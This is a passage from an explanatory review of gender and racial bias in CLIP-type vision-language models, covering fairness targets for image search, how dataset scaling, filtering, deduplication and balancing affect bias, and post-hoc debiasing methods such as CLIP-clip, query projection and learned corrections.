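Wang et al. and Kong et al. favour equal shares of women and men, because a neutral query gives no reason to prefer one gender and both the workforce and the archive may reflect past discrimination. Kay et al. add that balanced results could make people's views of occupations less stereotyped over time. But balanced results misrepresent the workforce. By Kay et al.'s equation, showing 50% women instead of 90% on a page of nurses would lower a viewer's estimate of the share of nurses who are women by 2.8 percentage points on average, making an accurate estimate slightly worse. Their participants also rated results more highly when the gender balance fitted the occupation. And if an archive has very few pictures of male nurses, a search engine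 can only reach equal shares by showing pictures that match the query poorly.

Search results that match the workforce avoid misleading viewers, and Google's 2013 results would have needed only small changes to match it. But such results present existing inequality as normal, which may discourage people from entering a field. The target also depends on the country. The image generators in *BAFIS* did not exaggerate gender differences relative to German employment figures, while earlier research found that such models did relative to US figures. For a query like "a person is cooking", there may be no suitable employment figures.

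The archive's own gender shares are the best target for testing a model, because they separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of the collection. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* uses the dataset's shares this way. In *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*, Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead define fairness as the embedding for "a photo of a doctor" being equally similar to those for a male and a female doctor. A ranking that met this standard perfectly would tend to reproduce the archive's shares, because it would favour neither gender.

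Kong and colleagues object that an archive's shares can themselves be biased. If 95% of an archive's pictures of engineers show men, a page of results with no women is almost perfect by this standard. The measured bias also depends on which pictures the results are compared with. If an archive has as many women as men overall but mostly men among its engineers, an accurate search for engineers will look biased compared with the whole archive, but not compared with its pictures of engineers.

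These targets serve different purposes. Comparing the results with the relevant pictures in the archive shows what CLIP adds. People who run a search service must also decide what their users should see, which measuring the model can't settle. In the University of Washington's *Who's a CEO?* (2015), Munson said that designers might reach different conclusions but should at least make the choice consciously. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) applies this idea to image generators by letting users set the target and recording it, so that others can check the results against it. For search, publishing the number of women and men on each results page and in the archive would let readers apply whichever target they consider fair.

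## Whether larger, filtered or balanced training data reduces the bias

CLIP learns its stereotypes from pairs of pictures and captions, so changing the pairs should change the stereotypes. Developers mainly change their training data by collecting more of it, filtering out pairs whose captions match the pictures poorly, removing near-duplicates, or balancing how often different groups of people appear. They usually do the first three to raise accuracy or cut costs, and any effect on social bias is a by-product.

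### From 400 million pairs to two billion

Adding data weakens a stereotype only if the new pictures are less stereotyped than the old ones. If women appear in 90% of the pictures captioned "nurse" in both a collection of 400 million image-caption pairs and one of two billion, the loss is lowest at the same similarity gap for both. The larger collection gives the model more examples from which to learn the stereotype.

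Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, compared OpenCLIP models with the same architecture, trained on either LAION-400M or the larger LAION-2B. They used neutral photographs of the 597 volunteers in the Chicago Face Database and eight labels: "human being" and the seven crime and non-human labels from OpenAI's original test. The table shows the percentage of each group labelled "criminal", first with LAION-400M and then with LAION-2B.

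| Group | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 99 → 80 | 89 → 49 | 12 → 77 |
| Latino men | 98 → 51 | 84 → 38 | 2 → 71 |
| White men | 89 → 33 | 63 → 27 | 8 → 61 |
| Asian men | 89 → 10 | 42 → 10 | 0 → 29 |
| Black women | 81 → 8 | 44 → 33 | 21 → 41 |
| Latina women | 16 → 1 | 21 → 14 | 4 → 39 |
| White women | 9 → 1 | 13 → 21 | 2 → 23 |
| Asian women | 11 → 0 | 7 → 2 | 0 → 7 |

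In the two smaller models, training on the larger dataset made the label "criminal" less common for nearly every group, by an average of 39 percentage points in ViT-B/32 and 21 in ViT-B/16. In ViT-L/14, which has nearly three times as many parameters, it made the label more common for every group, by an average of 38 points. When trained on LAION-2B, all three models chose "criminal" most often for Black men and second most often for Latino men.

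Among men, the rise in "criminal" in ViT-L/14 was mostly a switch from "suspicious person", and the share with some crime label hardly changed. For Black men in this breakdown, "criminal" rose by 63 points while "suspicious person" fell by 65. For White men, the figures were 54 and 52. Asian men were the exception, receiving "human being" 50 points more often. White women fared worst, receiving "human being" 56 points less often and both "criminal" and "suspicious person" more often. The opposite switch occurred in ViT-B/32, where "criminal" fell by 69 points for Black women but "suspicious person" rose by 62.

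Because "human being" is the only harmless label, a small change in how well that phrase fits a portrait can change the answer for hundreds of faces. Birhane and colleagues warn that a synonym for "human being" or a different prompt could reverse the results. They add that differences in batch size and length of training probably also played a role. Each number comes from only one or two training runs, so the study can't establish that more data makes large models more prejudiced. It does show that five times as much data doesn't reliably fix the bias. It also qualifies *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps*, which reported in 2023 that going from 400 million to two billion pairs halved the score for "human being" and raised the score for "criminal" for Black faces.

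Al Sahili and colleagues made the same comparison with FairFace and PATA. ViT-L/14 gave crime labels to 3% of FairFace pictures with either training dataset, so the jump in the table above depends heavily on which labels and photographs are used. But the gaps between groups tended to widen. The next table shows their Max Skew for crime labels, which is 0 when all groups receive the labels equally often.

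| Pictures and model | Gender gap, 400M → 2B | Race gap, 400M → 2B |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace, ViT-B/32 | 0.45 → 1.07 | 1.64 → 1.30 |
| FairFace, ViT-L/14 | 2.18 → 2.65 | 2.76 → 4.02 |
| PATA, ViT-B/32 | 1.86 → 1.98 | 0.69 → 1.34 |
| PATA, ViT-L/14 | 3.10 → 1.24 | 2.18 → 4.64 |

Six of the eight gaps in crime labels grew, although such ratios are unstable when the models choose these labels so rarely. The models chose words about warmth and power much more often, and for these some gaps grew and others shrank. Al Sahili and colleagues write that every measure got worse, but across all 24 comparisons in their results, 14 gaps grew and 10 shrank.

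They also conclude that the source of the data matters more than its amount. The source clearly matters, but neither OpenAI's data nor LAION-400M is consistently fairer. For FairFace crime labels, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 had a much smaller gender gap than the LAION-400M version, while OpenAI's ViT-B/32 had a larger gap than its LAION-400M counterpart.

### Blond men and country cars

Sarridis and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about large datasets after measuring the worst-group accuracy of 194 models. They used the test with blond and non-blond celebrities and UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures. Each composite shows a city car (such as a sedan) or a country car (such as a pickup) on a city or country background, with a second object such as a traffic light or a cow. A pickup on a city street beside a traffic light has two misleading cues.

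The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare rankings. A value of 1 would mean that the models rank in the same order by size as by accuracy.

| | ImageNet accuracy | Hair colour, worst group | Cars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Dataset size | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

All the figures except the 0.05 are statistically significant. On this evidence, models trained on more data are less affected by misleading cues, but larger models have no such advantage on the harder test.

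Larger models often have better training data too, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differ only in size. Across 26 comparisons, the larger model's ImageNet accuracy was 2.6 points higher on average, but its worst-group accuracy was 0.6 points lower for hair colour and 4.2 points lower for cars. The correlation of 0.48 for hair colour is therefore probably due to larger models' training data.

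The advantage of more data is also less certain than the correlations suggest. The study includes two architectures trained on both LAION-400M and LAION-2B. With the larger dataset, ViT-B/16 gained 3.7 points on hair colour and 0.8 on cars, while ViT-B/32 lost 1.6 points on hair colour and gained 14 on cars. On hair colour, the study's only social test, the move from LAION-400M to LAION-2B that Birhane and colleagues examined made little difference in either direction.

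Data quality seemed to matter more than quantity, at least for cars. Models trained on the carefully selected DFNDR-2B dataset averaged 78.7% in the worst group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to selection, although the two sets of models also differ in design. On hair colour, the same two sets of models scored 78.0% and 77.7%. Selection may have helped models ignore cows and traffic lights, but it had no visible effect on gender bias.

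These results are compatible with those for crime labels because the two kinds of test measure different things. A photograph of a blond man shows his hair colour, and a model trained on more pictures of blond men is more likely to identify it correctly. A neutral portrait gives no evidence of whether someone is a criminal, so the model can only rely on which faces appeared beside such words in its training data, and a larger dataset lets it learn those associations more precisely. In their study of 43 CLIP models, Wolfe and colleagues found human-like impressions of traits that nobody can see in a face, such as trustworthiness and sexuality, only in models trained on the largest dataset.

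### When CLIP selects the data

Most web captions describe their pictures badly or not at all, and developers often use OpenAI's CLIP to find those that match. LAION's developers kept pairs that passed a similarity threshold of 0.3 for LAION-400M and 0.28 for LAION-2B. *DataComp* (2023), a benchmark for methods of selecting training data, instead kept the best-scoring 30% of a pool of 12.8 billion pairs.

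Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, examined which people this filter removes. They applied it to 12.8 million pairs from DataComp's pool and compared the share of each group's pairs that it kept. They identified the groups by searching captions for identity words and running Amazon's face analysis software on a sample of the pictures.

In about 11,000 pictures with exactly one detected face, the software labelled 42.1% more faces male than female. After filtering, the male surplus was 63.9%. The filter kept about 25% of the pictures labelled female and 29% of those labelled male. For every 1,000 pictures labelled female and 1,421 labelled male before filtering, roughly 248 and 406 remained. A difference of less than four percentage points between the pass rates was enough to widen the gap this much.

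A second method of labelling gender, based on similarity to the Chicago photographs, showed a smaller increase in the male surplus, from 26% to 39%. Girls and young women passed more often than boys and young men, but older women passed less often than older men.

Hong and colleagues call this exclusion amplification, because the filter removes a larger share of the groups that were already scarce. The term fits their results for gender and for language, where English was the most common and had the highest pass rate. It doesn't fit their results for race. White faces made up two-thirds of the sample but passed less often than Latino and Black faces. Only Asian faces had a lower pass rate.

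Stereotypes depend more on the words in the captions than on how many people from each group appear in the data. Hong and colleagues compared how often captions containing the same word passed the filter when they mentioned a man and when they mentioned a woman. Captions with "technology", "career" or "person" passed more often when they mentioned men, and captions with "queen" or "valentines" passed more often when they mentioned women.

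Filtering training data with CLIP can pass its bias on to the next model. Suppose 1,000 pictures of women and 1,000 of men have captions with the word "career", and CLIP rates the men's pictures as slightly better matches. A filter based on those ratings keeps 300 of the women's pairs and 350 of the men's, so the share of women falls from 50% to 46%. A new model trained on the remaining pairs learns a slight association between "career" and men that the unfiltered collection did not contain. If developers then use that model to filter another collection, it favours men's pictures again.

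Made-up captions for Eileen Collins's portrait had shown in 2021 that a CLIP filter could behave this way, and Hong and colleagues found the pattern in real captions. But they did not train models on the filtered and unfiltered pairs, so the effect on trained models remains an inference. They also point out that a group's pictures may come disproportionately from websites with good or bad captions, in which case even an unbiased filter would pass some groups' pictures more often than others'.

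They found that captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender" passed the filter less often than captions with other identity words. In a separate sample, 11 of 211 sexually explicit captions passed, about 5% compared with 30% of all pairs. If pornographic sites often use some of these identity words, the filter may have removed many of the captions because they were poor descriptions rather than because of whom they mention. Either way, models are then trained without those examples.

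*DataComp* checked its trained models and found that the best ones classed no more than 0.1% of any group's faces as non-human. But on the FairFace dataset, those trained on filtered data mistook 20.7% of Black men, 19.3% of East Asian men and 17% of Southeast Asian men for women. The developers had blurred the faces in the training pictures, which could explain some of these errors.

### Which datasets go with stronger associations

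Ghate and colleagues approached filtering from the other end, by comparing the associations of 131 finished models. Their finding that the dataset matters more than the architecture comes from a regression, which estimates the contribution of each design choice while holding the others constant. In simplified form it is

effect size = constant + model size + architecture + dataset + dataset size + error

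with both sizes on a logarithmic scale. The outcome is the effect size from 26 tests of whether a model places one group closer to pleasant things than another, in the direction known from studies of people. Datasets that a neural network had filtered for quality went with more bias than simpler ones, in one case with an effect size 0.608 higher than the baseline.

An increase of 0.608 is large, but eight of the 26 tests behind it measure harmless associations rather than prejudice, comparing flowers with insects or musical instruments with weapons. In these eight tests, models that perform better on standard tasks also have stronger associations, with correlations of 0.56 and 0.78. Filtering improves performance, so some of the increase may come from models learning more accurately which things people find pleasant.

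In the gender test, a positive score means that a model associates women more than men with pleasant things, as psychologists have found that people do. In two of the four versions of this test, better-performing models had lower scores (correlations of −0.51 and −0.27) because they associated men more with pleasant things. In an average over all 26 tests, this would appear as a reduction in bias.

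The regression suggests that filtering for a close match between picture and caption doesn't weaken a model's associations and probably strengthens many of them, both welcome and unwelcome. This would also explain why selected data helped so much with cars in the study by Sarridis and colleagues.

### Choosing which near-duplicate to keep

Web collections contain many near-identical pictures, such as dozens of stock photos of a smiling doctor with folded arms. Removing the duplicates saves training time. SemDeDup, a widely used method, computes an embedding for every picture and groups the embeddings into clusters. Within each cluster, it treats pictures whose similarity exceeds a threshold as duplicates and keeps only the one farthest from the cluster's centre.

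This rule ignores who is in the pictures. If nine of ten near-identical photos show a male doctor and one shows a female doctor, the woman's photo may or may not survive. Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *FairDeDup*, replaced only this last step. They wrote short descriptions of 110 combinations of age, gender, skin tone and ethnicity, and measured how similar each picture is to each description. FairDeDup then works through a cluster in four steps:

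1. It picks a picture at random and finds its near-duplicates.
2. It checks which description has the lowest average similarity to the pictures kept so far.
3. It keeps the near-duplicate that best matches this description and discards the rest.
4. It updates the averages and moves on to the next picture.

For example, if the medical photos kept so far have an average similarity of 0.24 to "a photo of a man" and 0.21 to "a photo of a woman", FairDeDup next keeps the photo closest to "a photo of a woman". It calculates the averages separately for each cluster. Otherwise it could make up for a shortage of female doctors by keeping more female nurses, which would equalise the totals but leave the stereotype in place.

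Slyman and colleagues trained one ViT-B/16 model on all of LAION-400M that was still online, one on the half that SemDeDup kept, and one on the half that FairDeDup kept. On FACET they measured how much more often a model recognised an occupation for one group than for another, in percentage points. On FairFace they computed MaxSkew over the top 1,000 search results, with each group's share of the dataset as the target. Lower values are better in every row.

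| Measure | All data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACET, gender, average gap | 10.4 | 11.3 | 10.9 |
| FACET, gender, largest gap | 30.3 | 34.6 | 29.8 |
| FACET, skin tone, average gap | 10.0 | 11.2 | 10.5 |
| FACET, skin tone, largest gap | 35.4 | 34.2 | 32.0 |
| FACET, middle-aged and young, average gap | 6.3 | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| FACET, middle-aged and older, average gap | 9.8 | 9.6 | 8.7 |
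| FairFace, gender | 0.123 | 0.153 | 0.125 |
| FairFace, race | 0.432 | 0.401 | 0.372 |
| FairFace, age | 0.241 | 0.224 | 0.296 |

For gender, ordinary deduplication made every measure worse, and FairDeDup reversed most of that effect. FairDeDup did better than the full dataset on race in FairFace but worse on age. Accuracy barely fell, with the right class among the model's top five guesses for 89.9% of ImageNet pictures using the full dataset and 89.7% using either deduplicated half.

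Many of these differences are small, and with only one training run per method, nobody knows how much they would vary by chance. The largest gaps are especially uncertain because each comes from a single occupation, which could be included with as few as 25 people per group. At that size, one person changes a group's result by four points. Applying both methods to FACET's own labelled pictures, with ten random starting points, gives better evidence that the rule works as intended. People other than men made up 32.9% of the originals, 31.9% after SemDeDup and 32.3% after FairDeDup. The difference between the methods was consistent but less than half a percentage point.

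The method can also only choose among pictures in the same cluster. If the clustering has already separated male dancers from female ones, no group of near-duplicates contains both. CLIP also computes the similarities, so which pictures count as pictures of women depends on how CLIP itself represents women.

### Balancing numbers and balancing company

Deduplication only indirectly affects who appears in the data. *CLIP the Bias*, by Ibrahim Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tests the effect of deliberately balancing the data. An invented collection of 1,000 pictures shows why developers have to balance both representation (how often a group appears) and association (what it appears with).

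| | Women | Female pilots | Men | Male pilots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 400 | 10 | 600 | 60 |
| Equal numbers | 400 | 10 | 400 | 40 |
| Equal numbers, no link to the job | 400 | 10 | 400 | 10 |

Dropping a third of the men at random leaves equal numbers of men and women, but 80% of the pilots are still men. To also remove the link between gender and being a pilot, the developer has to keep only 10 of the 60 male pilots and 390 of the 540 other men.

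The researchers' algorithm, Multi-Modal Moment Matching or M4, finds such proportions for many attributes at once. It gives each picture a weight q between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability of keeping it. With s = 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and y = 1 for a pilot and 0 for anyone else, the weights have to meet two conditions:

mean of q × (s − 0.5) = 0

mean of q × (s − 0.5) × y = 0

When the first sum is zero, the numbers of women and men are equal, and when the second is zero, the same is true among pilots. In the example, q is 1 for all women, 10/60 for male pilots and 390/540 for other men, which makes both sums zero. Real data rarely allows an exact solution for every occupation, so M4 permits small deviations, penalises larger ones, and otherwise keeps the weights as even as possible. In the experiments, M4 could keep 90% of the pairs.

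Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained more than 150 models, most of them on a billion image-caption pairs from WebLI, Google's own web collection. They detected gender and occupation in the picture and the caption separately and balanced both. To test for representation bias, they had each model label random ImageNet pictures as showing a man or a woman. Few of these pictures show people, so an unbiased model should favour neither label. To test for association bias, they compared how strongly each model linked occupations to pictures of men and of women. Balancing reduced both kinds of bias without making the models worse at telling women from men. Training longer on the original data increased association bias.

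In a later experiment, balancing the training data weakened the association between gender and occupation, but most of it remained. The researchers trained two SigLIP models on 10 billion examples each, one with balancing and one without. They showed each model a random picture of a man and one of a woman and asked which person had a given job. For the most skewed occupation on FairFace, the gap between how often the model chose each gender fell from 38.8 to 29.9 percentage points. The balanced model chose the favoured gender about 65% of the time instead of 69%, while an unbiased model would choose each gender 50% of the time. On two other sets of pictures, the gap fell from 38.2 to 33.7 points and from 28.4 to 20.5.

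### Why balanced data still carries the stereotype

One reason is that an occupation is associated with many things besides gender. Even if equal numbers of men and women appear as pilots, cockpits look like other machinery, which appears mostly with men elsewhere in the collection. The model can then still associate "pilot" with men through the machinery. Features that carry information about gender in this way are called proxies.

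To balance the proxies too, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues asked a language model for a list of them, which included "computer" and "briefcase", and used M4 to remove their links to gender. This further reduced the models' general preference for "man" or "woman", but it made the associations between gender and occupations worse than balancing without proxies did. The researchers suggest that the balancing conditions conflict. A photo of a woman at a computer may help to balance "computer" but upset the balance for "secretary", and with a limited supply of pictures the algorithm can't fully meet both conditions.

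A longer list would probably make this conflict worse, and no list could be complete. Hairstyles, clothes, rooms and camera angles can all indicate gender, and a model can use features that people have no word for. Balancing also depends on software to detect gender and occupations, and can't correct for people the software mislabels. The experiments covered only perceived gender. Race would be harder to balance, since it has more categories, fewer pictures in most of them and less reliable labels.

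In the main experiments, balancing also improved the models' classification accuracy on average but made image search worse. The researchers traced both effects to M4 having removed mostly pictures of people. The classification benchmark ImageNet contains few people, so the models benefited from seeing relatively more objects, whereas more than 40% of the pictures in the search benchmark MS-COCO show people.

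The two SigLIP models did not have this problem. With balancing, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 77.0% to 77.5%, and the rate at which the model ranked a correct caption in its top five on MS-COCO rose from 86.0% to 87.1%. These models differed from the earlier ones in their loss function, amount of training and use of a filter for well-matched pairs, so it is unclear which change was responsible. If the filter shares the tendencies that Hong and colleagues found in CLIP, filtering after balancing could undo part of the balance.

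Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also tested the timing of balancing by switching some models between original and balanced data partway through training. The general preference for one gender followed whichever data came last, even if it made up only the final 10% of training. Associations with occupations changed slowly, in proportion to the total time spent on balanced data, whether it came first or last. A short round of extra training can therefore correct a finished model's general preference for men, but to weaken its association between pilots and men, developers need to balance the data from the start.

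## Correcting a model that is already trained

Few people who use CLIP could retrain it on better data. OpenAI has not released its image-caption pairs, and training on hundreds of millions of pairs costs more than most developers can afford. Researchers have therefore looked for corrections that work on a finished model. These change the image embeddings, the query embeddings, both, or only the list of results a user sees.

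### Dropping dimensions

Wang and colleagues, who introduced Bias@K, also proposed a correction called CLIP-clip. It deletes the dimensions of the embedding (the individual numbers in the list) that carry the most information about gender. It needs pictures with gender labels, but no training:

1. Compute the embeddings of the labelled pictures.
2. Estimate each dimension's mutual information with the gender label.
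3. Delete the 100 dimensions with the highest values, which leaves about 400.
4. Delete the same dimensions from the text embeddings and compute cosine similarities from the rest.

Mutual information is the average PMI over all combinations of two things, and it measures how much one reveals about the other. Suppose half of the pictures show women, and a dimension has a high value in 80% of the women's pictures and 20% of the men's. Its mutual information with gender is

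0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5) = 0.28 bits

out of the 1 bit that would settle the person's gender. A dimension that is high equally often for women and men would score 0.

The table shows the effect on searches with gender-neutral captions.

| Pictures searched | Bias@10 | Right picture in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO, 1,000 | 0.265 → 0.206 | 88.0% → 86.0% |
| MS-COCO, 5,000 | 0.213 → 0.161 | 64.7% → 62.0% |
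| Flickr30K | 0.359 → 0.295 | 93.6% → 91.3% |

Bias fell by about a fifth, and accuracy fell by two to three percentage points. Accuracy drops quickly as more dimensions are deleted, because each one also carries information besides gender. With 400 deleted, the right picture reached the top ten in only 34.2% of searches on the smaller MS-COCO set.

CLIP-clip deletes the dimensions that reveal the most about gender, whichever way they push a particular word. On the Google pictures of 100 occupations, this reduced the average gap between a job title's similarity to men and to women from 0.0111 to 0.0064. The gap grew for "doctor" and "police officer", although it stayed below 0.01. A likely reason is that the gap is the sum of contributions from many dimensions, some of which cancel. If one dimension puts "doctor" 0.005 closer to men and another puts it 0.004 closer to women, the gap is only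 0.001, and deleting the second dimension raises it to 0.005.

Wang, Zhang and Sang (2022), in *FairCLIP*, found larger failures with CLIP-clip. They used CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, to choose which dimensions to delete, then searched three face datasets for people described by words such as "smart" and "poor". CLIP-clip lowered the gender skew by 6% on other CelebA portraits, but raised it by 34% on UTKFace and 46% on FairFace. The dimensions that reveal gender in one set of pictures may therefore be the wrong ones to delete for another.

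### Learned prompts

In *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022) change only the query. CLIP's text encoder first turns each word into a vector. They put two extra vectors, which correspond to no actual word, in front of the query and train only these two vectors.

The training uses FairFace pictures with gender labels and ten queries, such as "a photo of a smart person" and "a photo of a criminal person". A small network, the adversary, predicts the person's gender from a picture's ten similarity scores. This is easy if pictures of women tend to score higher for "friendly" and lower for "criminal". Training adjusts the two extra vectors until the adversary predicts gender poorly.

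The simplest way to defeat the adversary is to make every query meaningless. Berg and colleagues therefore added a second goal of still matching ordinary Flickr30K photographs with their captions. They tested each version by searching FairFace with adjectives and Flickr30K with captions, and ran CLIP-clip on the same model at several strengths.

| Correction | MaxSkew, gender, FairFace | Right picture in the top five, Flickr30K |
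|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 85.9% |
| Extra vectors, adversary only | 0.073 | 64.2% |
| Extra vectors, captions only | 0.247 | 90.6% |
| Extra vectors, both goals | 0.113 | 88.5% |
| CLIP-clip, mild | 0.122 | 82.6% |
| CLIP-clip, stronger | 0.073 | 78.5% |

When trained with both goals, the learned vectors halved the skew, and search accuracy rose because of the additional training on Flickr30K. Removing bias lowered search accuracy by about two points compared with a version that had the same training but no adversary. Mild CLIP-clip reduced skew nearly as much but had no such training, so the comparison of search accuracy favours the learned vectors.

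### Projecting gender out of the query

If one direction in the embedding space stands for gender, simple geometry can remove it. In two dimensions, let the first number say how much an embedding has to do with nursing and the second how female (positive) or male (negative) it is. Suppose these are the embeddings:

| | Embedding | Similarity to "nurse" | Similarity after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
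| "Nurse" | (0.96, 0.28) | | |
| Picture of a female nurse | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Picture of a male nurse | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The gender direction is g = (0, 1). To remove it from an embedding z, subtract the part of z that points along g:

z′ = z − (z · g) g

For "nurse" this gives (0.96, 0.28) − 0.28 × (0, 1) = (0.96, 0), or (1, 0) after scaling back to length 1. Both pictures now have a similarity of 0.8, although neither picture's embedding has changed.

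Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, find the directions with words alone, so their method needs no pictures, labels or training. They embed phrases such as "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female", put these embeddings into the columns of a matrix A, and multiply every query by

P₀ = I − A (AᵀA)⁻¹ Aᵀ

where I is the matrix that changes nothing. With a single column of length 1, this is the same as the formula above.

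When A has two columns, the projection can remove too much. If A contains "a photo of a female nurse" at (0.8, 0.6) and "a photo of a male nurse" at (0.8, −0.6), the projection removes every combination of the two. In two dimensions, those combinations cover the whole space, so "nurse" becomes (0, 0). Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so much of the information survives, but Lian and colleagues point out that the projection still removes what the phrases have in common, such as the occupation. They instead use the difference between the two phrases, which in this example is (0, 1.2) and contains only gender.

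Chuang and colleagues address errors in the directions with a calibration step. They list pairs of phrases that should mean the same once gender is gone, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor", and look for a matrix P that stays close to P₀ but brings the pairs together. It minimises

|P − P₀|² + (λ/n) Σ |P zᵢ − P zⱼ|²

over n pairs, where λ sets how much the pairs count. The solution first shrinks every direction in which the pairs differ and then applies P₀. A direction in which a single pair differs by 1.2 shrinks by a factor of 1 + λ × 1.2². With λ = 1,000, the value Chuang and colleagues used, that is a factor of 1,441.

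On the test with blond and non-blond celebrities, calibrated projection raised ViT-L/14's accuracy for its worst group from 72.8% to 76.1%, while plain projection lowered it to 71.1%. Calibrated projection also reduced average accuracy from 87.6% to 86.2%. On FairFace, the benefit depended on the model. Calibrated projection halved the gender MaxSkew of ViT-B/32, from 0.206 to 0.102, but left that of ViT-L/14 almost unchanged (0.206 and 0.200). For race, the larger model improved more, with MaxSkew falling from 0.768 to 0.461.

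Stable Diffusion processes prompts with a CLIP-type text encoder, so the calibration step can also change the pictures it generates. Chuang and colleagues calibrated on 80 job titles and asked people to label pictures generated for 20 others. By their measure, the more common gender made up, on average, about 83% of the pictures for a job before the correction and 76% after.

### Learned corrections to the pictures

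Seth, Hemani and Agarwal (2023), in *DeAR*, leave the query alone and correct the image embeddings. They first train a classifier to predict race, gender and age group from the embeddings, using FairFace's labels. Then they freeze the classifier and train a single linear layer, R, whose output they add to each embedding E:

corrected embedding = E + R(E)

The training rewards R for keeping the corrected embedding close to the original, for making the classifier wrong, and for making its predictions uncertain. The uncertainty is needed because if the classifier always chose the wrong gender, anyone could recover the right one by reversing its answer. Ideally, the classifier gives each gender a probability of 50%.

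One method corrects for race, gender and age bias together, which CLIP-clip cannot do. But *A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks* (2024) argues that its results are sensitive to many settings, including the weight of each training goal.

Part of the evidence for the design is also weaker than it looks. Seth and colleagues argue that a linear layer can isolate gender because a linear function could predict the difference between "photo of a woman" and "photo of a man" from the difference between two pictures. They report almost no error on unseen pairs of pictures, but the two phrases were always the same, so the right answer was too. A function with a constant term could produce that answer without using the pictures.

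*FairCLIP* multiplies the image embeddings by a learned matrix. Training makes pictures of women and men equally similar to a learned description of gender, and makes other visible features, such as glasses and hats, stand out more. The skew fell by 35%, averaged over gender and age on three face datasets. On Flickr30K, the share of searches that ranked the right picture first fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The method needs more labels than the others because someone must also label features such as glasses and hats.

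### Why correcting one side can fail

Projection made the two nurses' pictures equally similar to "nurse" because they differed only along the text's gender direction. Suppose the male nurse's picture lies at (0.6, −0.8) instead. The corrected query, (1, 0), now has a similarity of 0.8 to the woman's picture and 0.6 to the man's. The query no longer has a gender component, but the pictures also differ along another direction, and the correction left them unchanged.

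Correcting only the text also weakens good matches. In the original example, the similarity between "nurse" and the picture of a female nurse fell from 0.94 to 0.80. In *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024) attribute much of the accuracy lost by earlier methods to the resulting mismatch between text and images.

Separate association tests on CLIP's image and text embeddings gave different results. The image embeddings significantly linked men with careers. The text embeddings had significant associations for race and for gender and science, linking women rather than men with science. The image embeddings linked men with science instead, but that effect was small and not significant. The tests are therefore good evidence that the two sets of embeddings differ, but weaker evidence that they contain opposite stereotypes. Either case is a problem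 for CLIP-clip, which finds the dimensions that reveal gender in images and then deletes the same dimensions from text.

Zhang and colleagues train a small module that sits behind both encoders. It estimates the part of an embedding that expresses gender, and the program subtracts that part. The module learns from labelled faces paired with phrases such as "a photo of a female person", and its training has two goals:

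- **Alignment.** The part it removes from a picture should resemble the part it removes from the matching phrase. Zhang and colleagues judge this by comparing each part with a large sample of recent embeddings of its own kind.
- **Swapped words.** After the subtraction, a phrase should match the same pictures whether it says "male" or "female". The remaining embeddings should also rank pictures and phrases much as the original CLIP did.

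The alignment step made little difference for gender, where MaxSkew on FairFace was 0.080 with it and 0.095 without it. Age skew fell only with alignment, from 0.657 to 0.608. Without it, the skew rose to 0.691.

Zhang and colleagues also compared their module with CLIP-clip and with Chuang and colleagues' calibrated projection, using ViT-B/16 for all three. The table shows the MaxSkew for gender. Methods that need training data were trained on FairFace.

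| Correction | FairFace | UTKFace | FACET | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.218 | 0.114 | 0.478 | 68.3% |
| CLIP-clip | 0.103 | 0.083 | 0.478 | 68.0% |
| Calibrated projection | 0.161 | 0.179 | 0.460 | 65.1% |
| Joint module | 0.080 | 0.040 | 0.446 | 68.1% |

The joint module did best on every measure of skew and lost almost no accuracy. The ranking is less clear elsewhere. On the largest model tested, CLIP-clip matched or beat the joint module on gender in most comparisons but lost more accuracy. On ViT-L/14, projection gave the lowest age skew on FairFace.

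No method reduced skew much on FACET, which shows whole people at work or play and so is closer to what users search than the cropped faces in FairFace and UTKFace. Some of the remaining skew may come from FACET itself, because about two-thirds of the people in it are men. If the target was an equal split, a ranking that ignored gender would still have a skew of about 0.29, which would leave about 0.16 of the remaining 0.446 unexplained.

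### Switching off sparse features

Projecting out a bias direction also removes any other information that lies along it. Sparse autoencoders allow finer corrections. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each embedding as a combination of a few features from a large set. The set has more features than the embedding has dimensions, so features can overlap in direction and still remain separate.

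Training minimises

|v − v̂|² + λ × (sum of all activations)

where v is the original embedding and v̂ is the one rebuilt from the active features. The second term makes activity costly, so the network prefers the explanation that uses the least of it.

Suppose an embedding has two numbers and the network has three features: "hospital" at (1, 0), "woman" at (0, 1) and "glasses" at (0.6, 0.8). A picture of a man with glasses lies at (0.6, 0.8). The network could represent it as 0.6 of "hospital" plus 0.8 of "woman", with a total activity of 1.4, or as 1.0 of "glasses". It uses "glasses", which has the lower total activity and is also correct, so switching off "woman" leaves this picture unchanged. Projecting out the direction (0, 1) would instead move the picture to (0.6, 0) and remove most of its "glasses" component.

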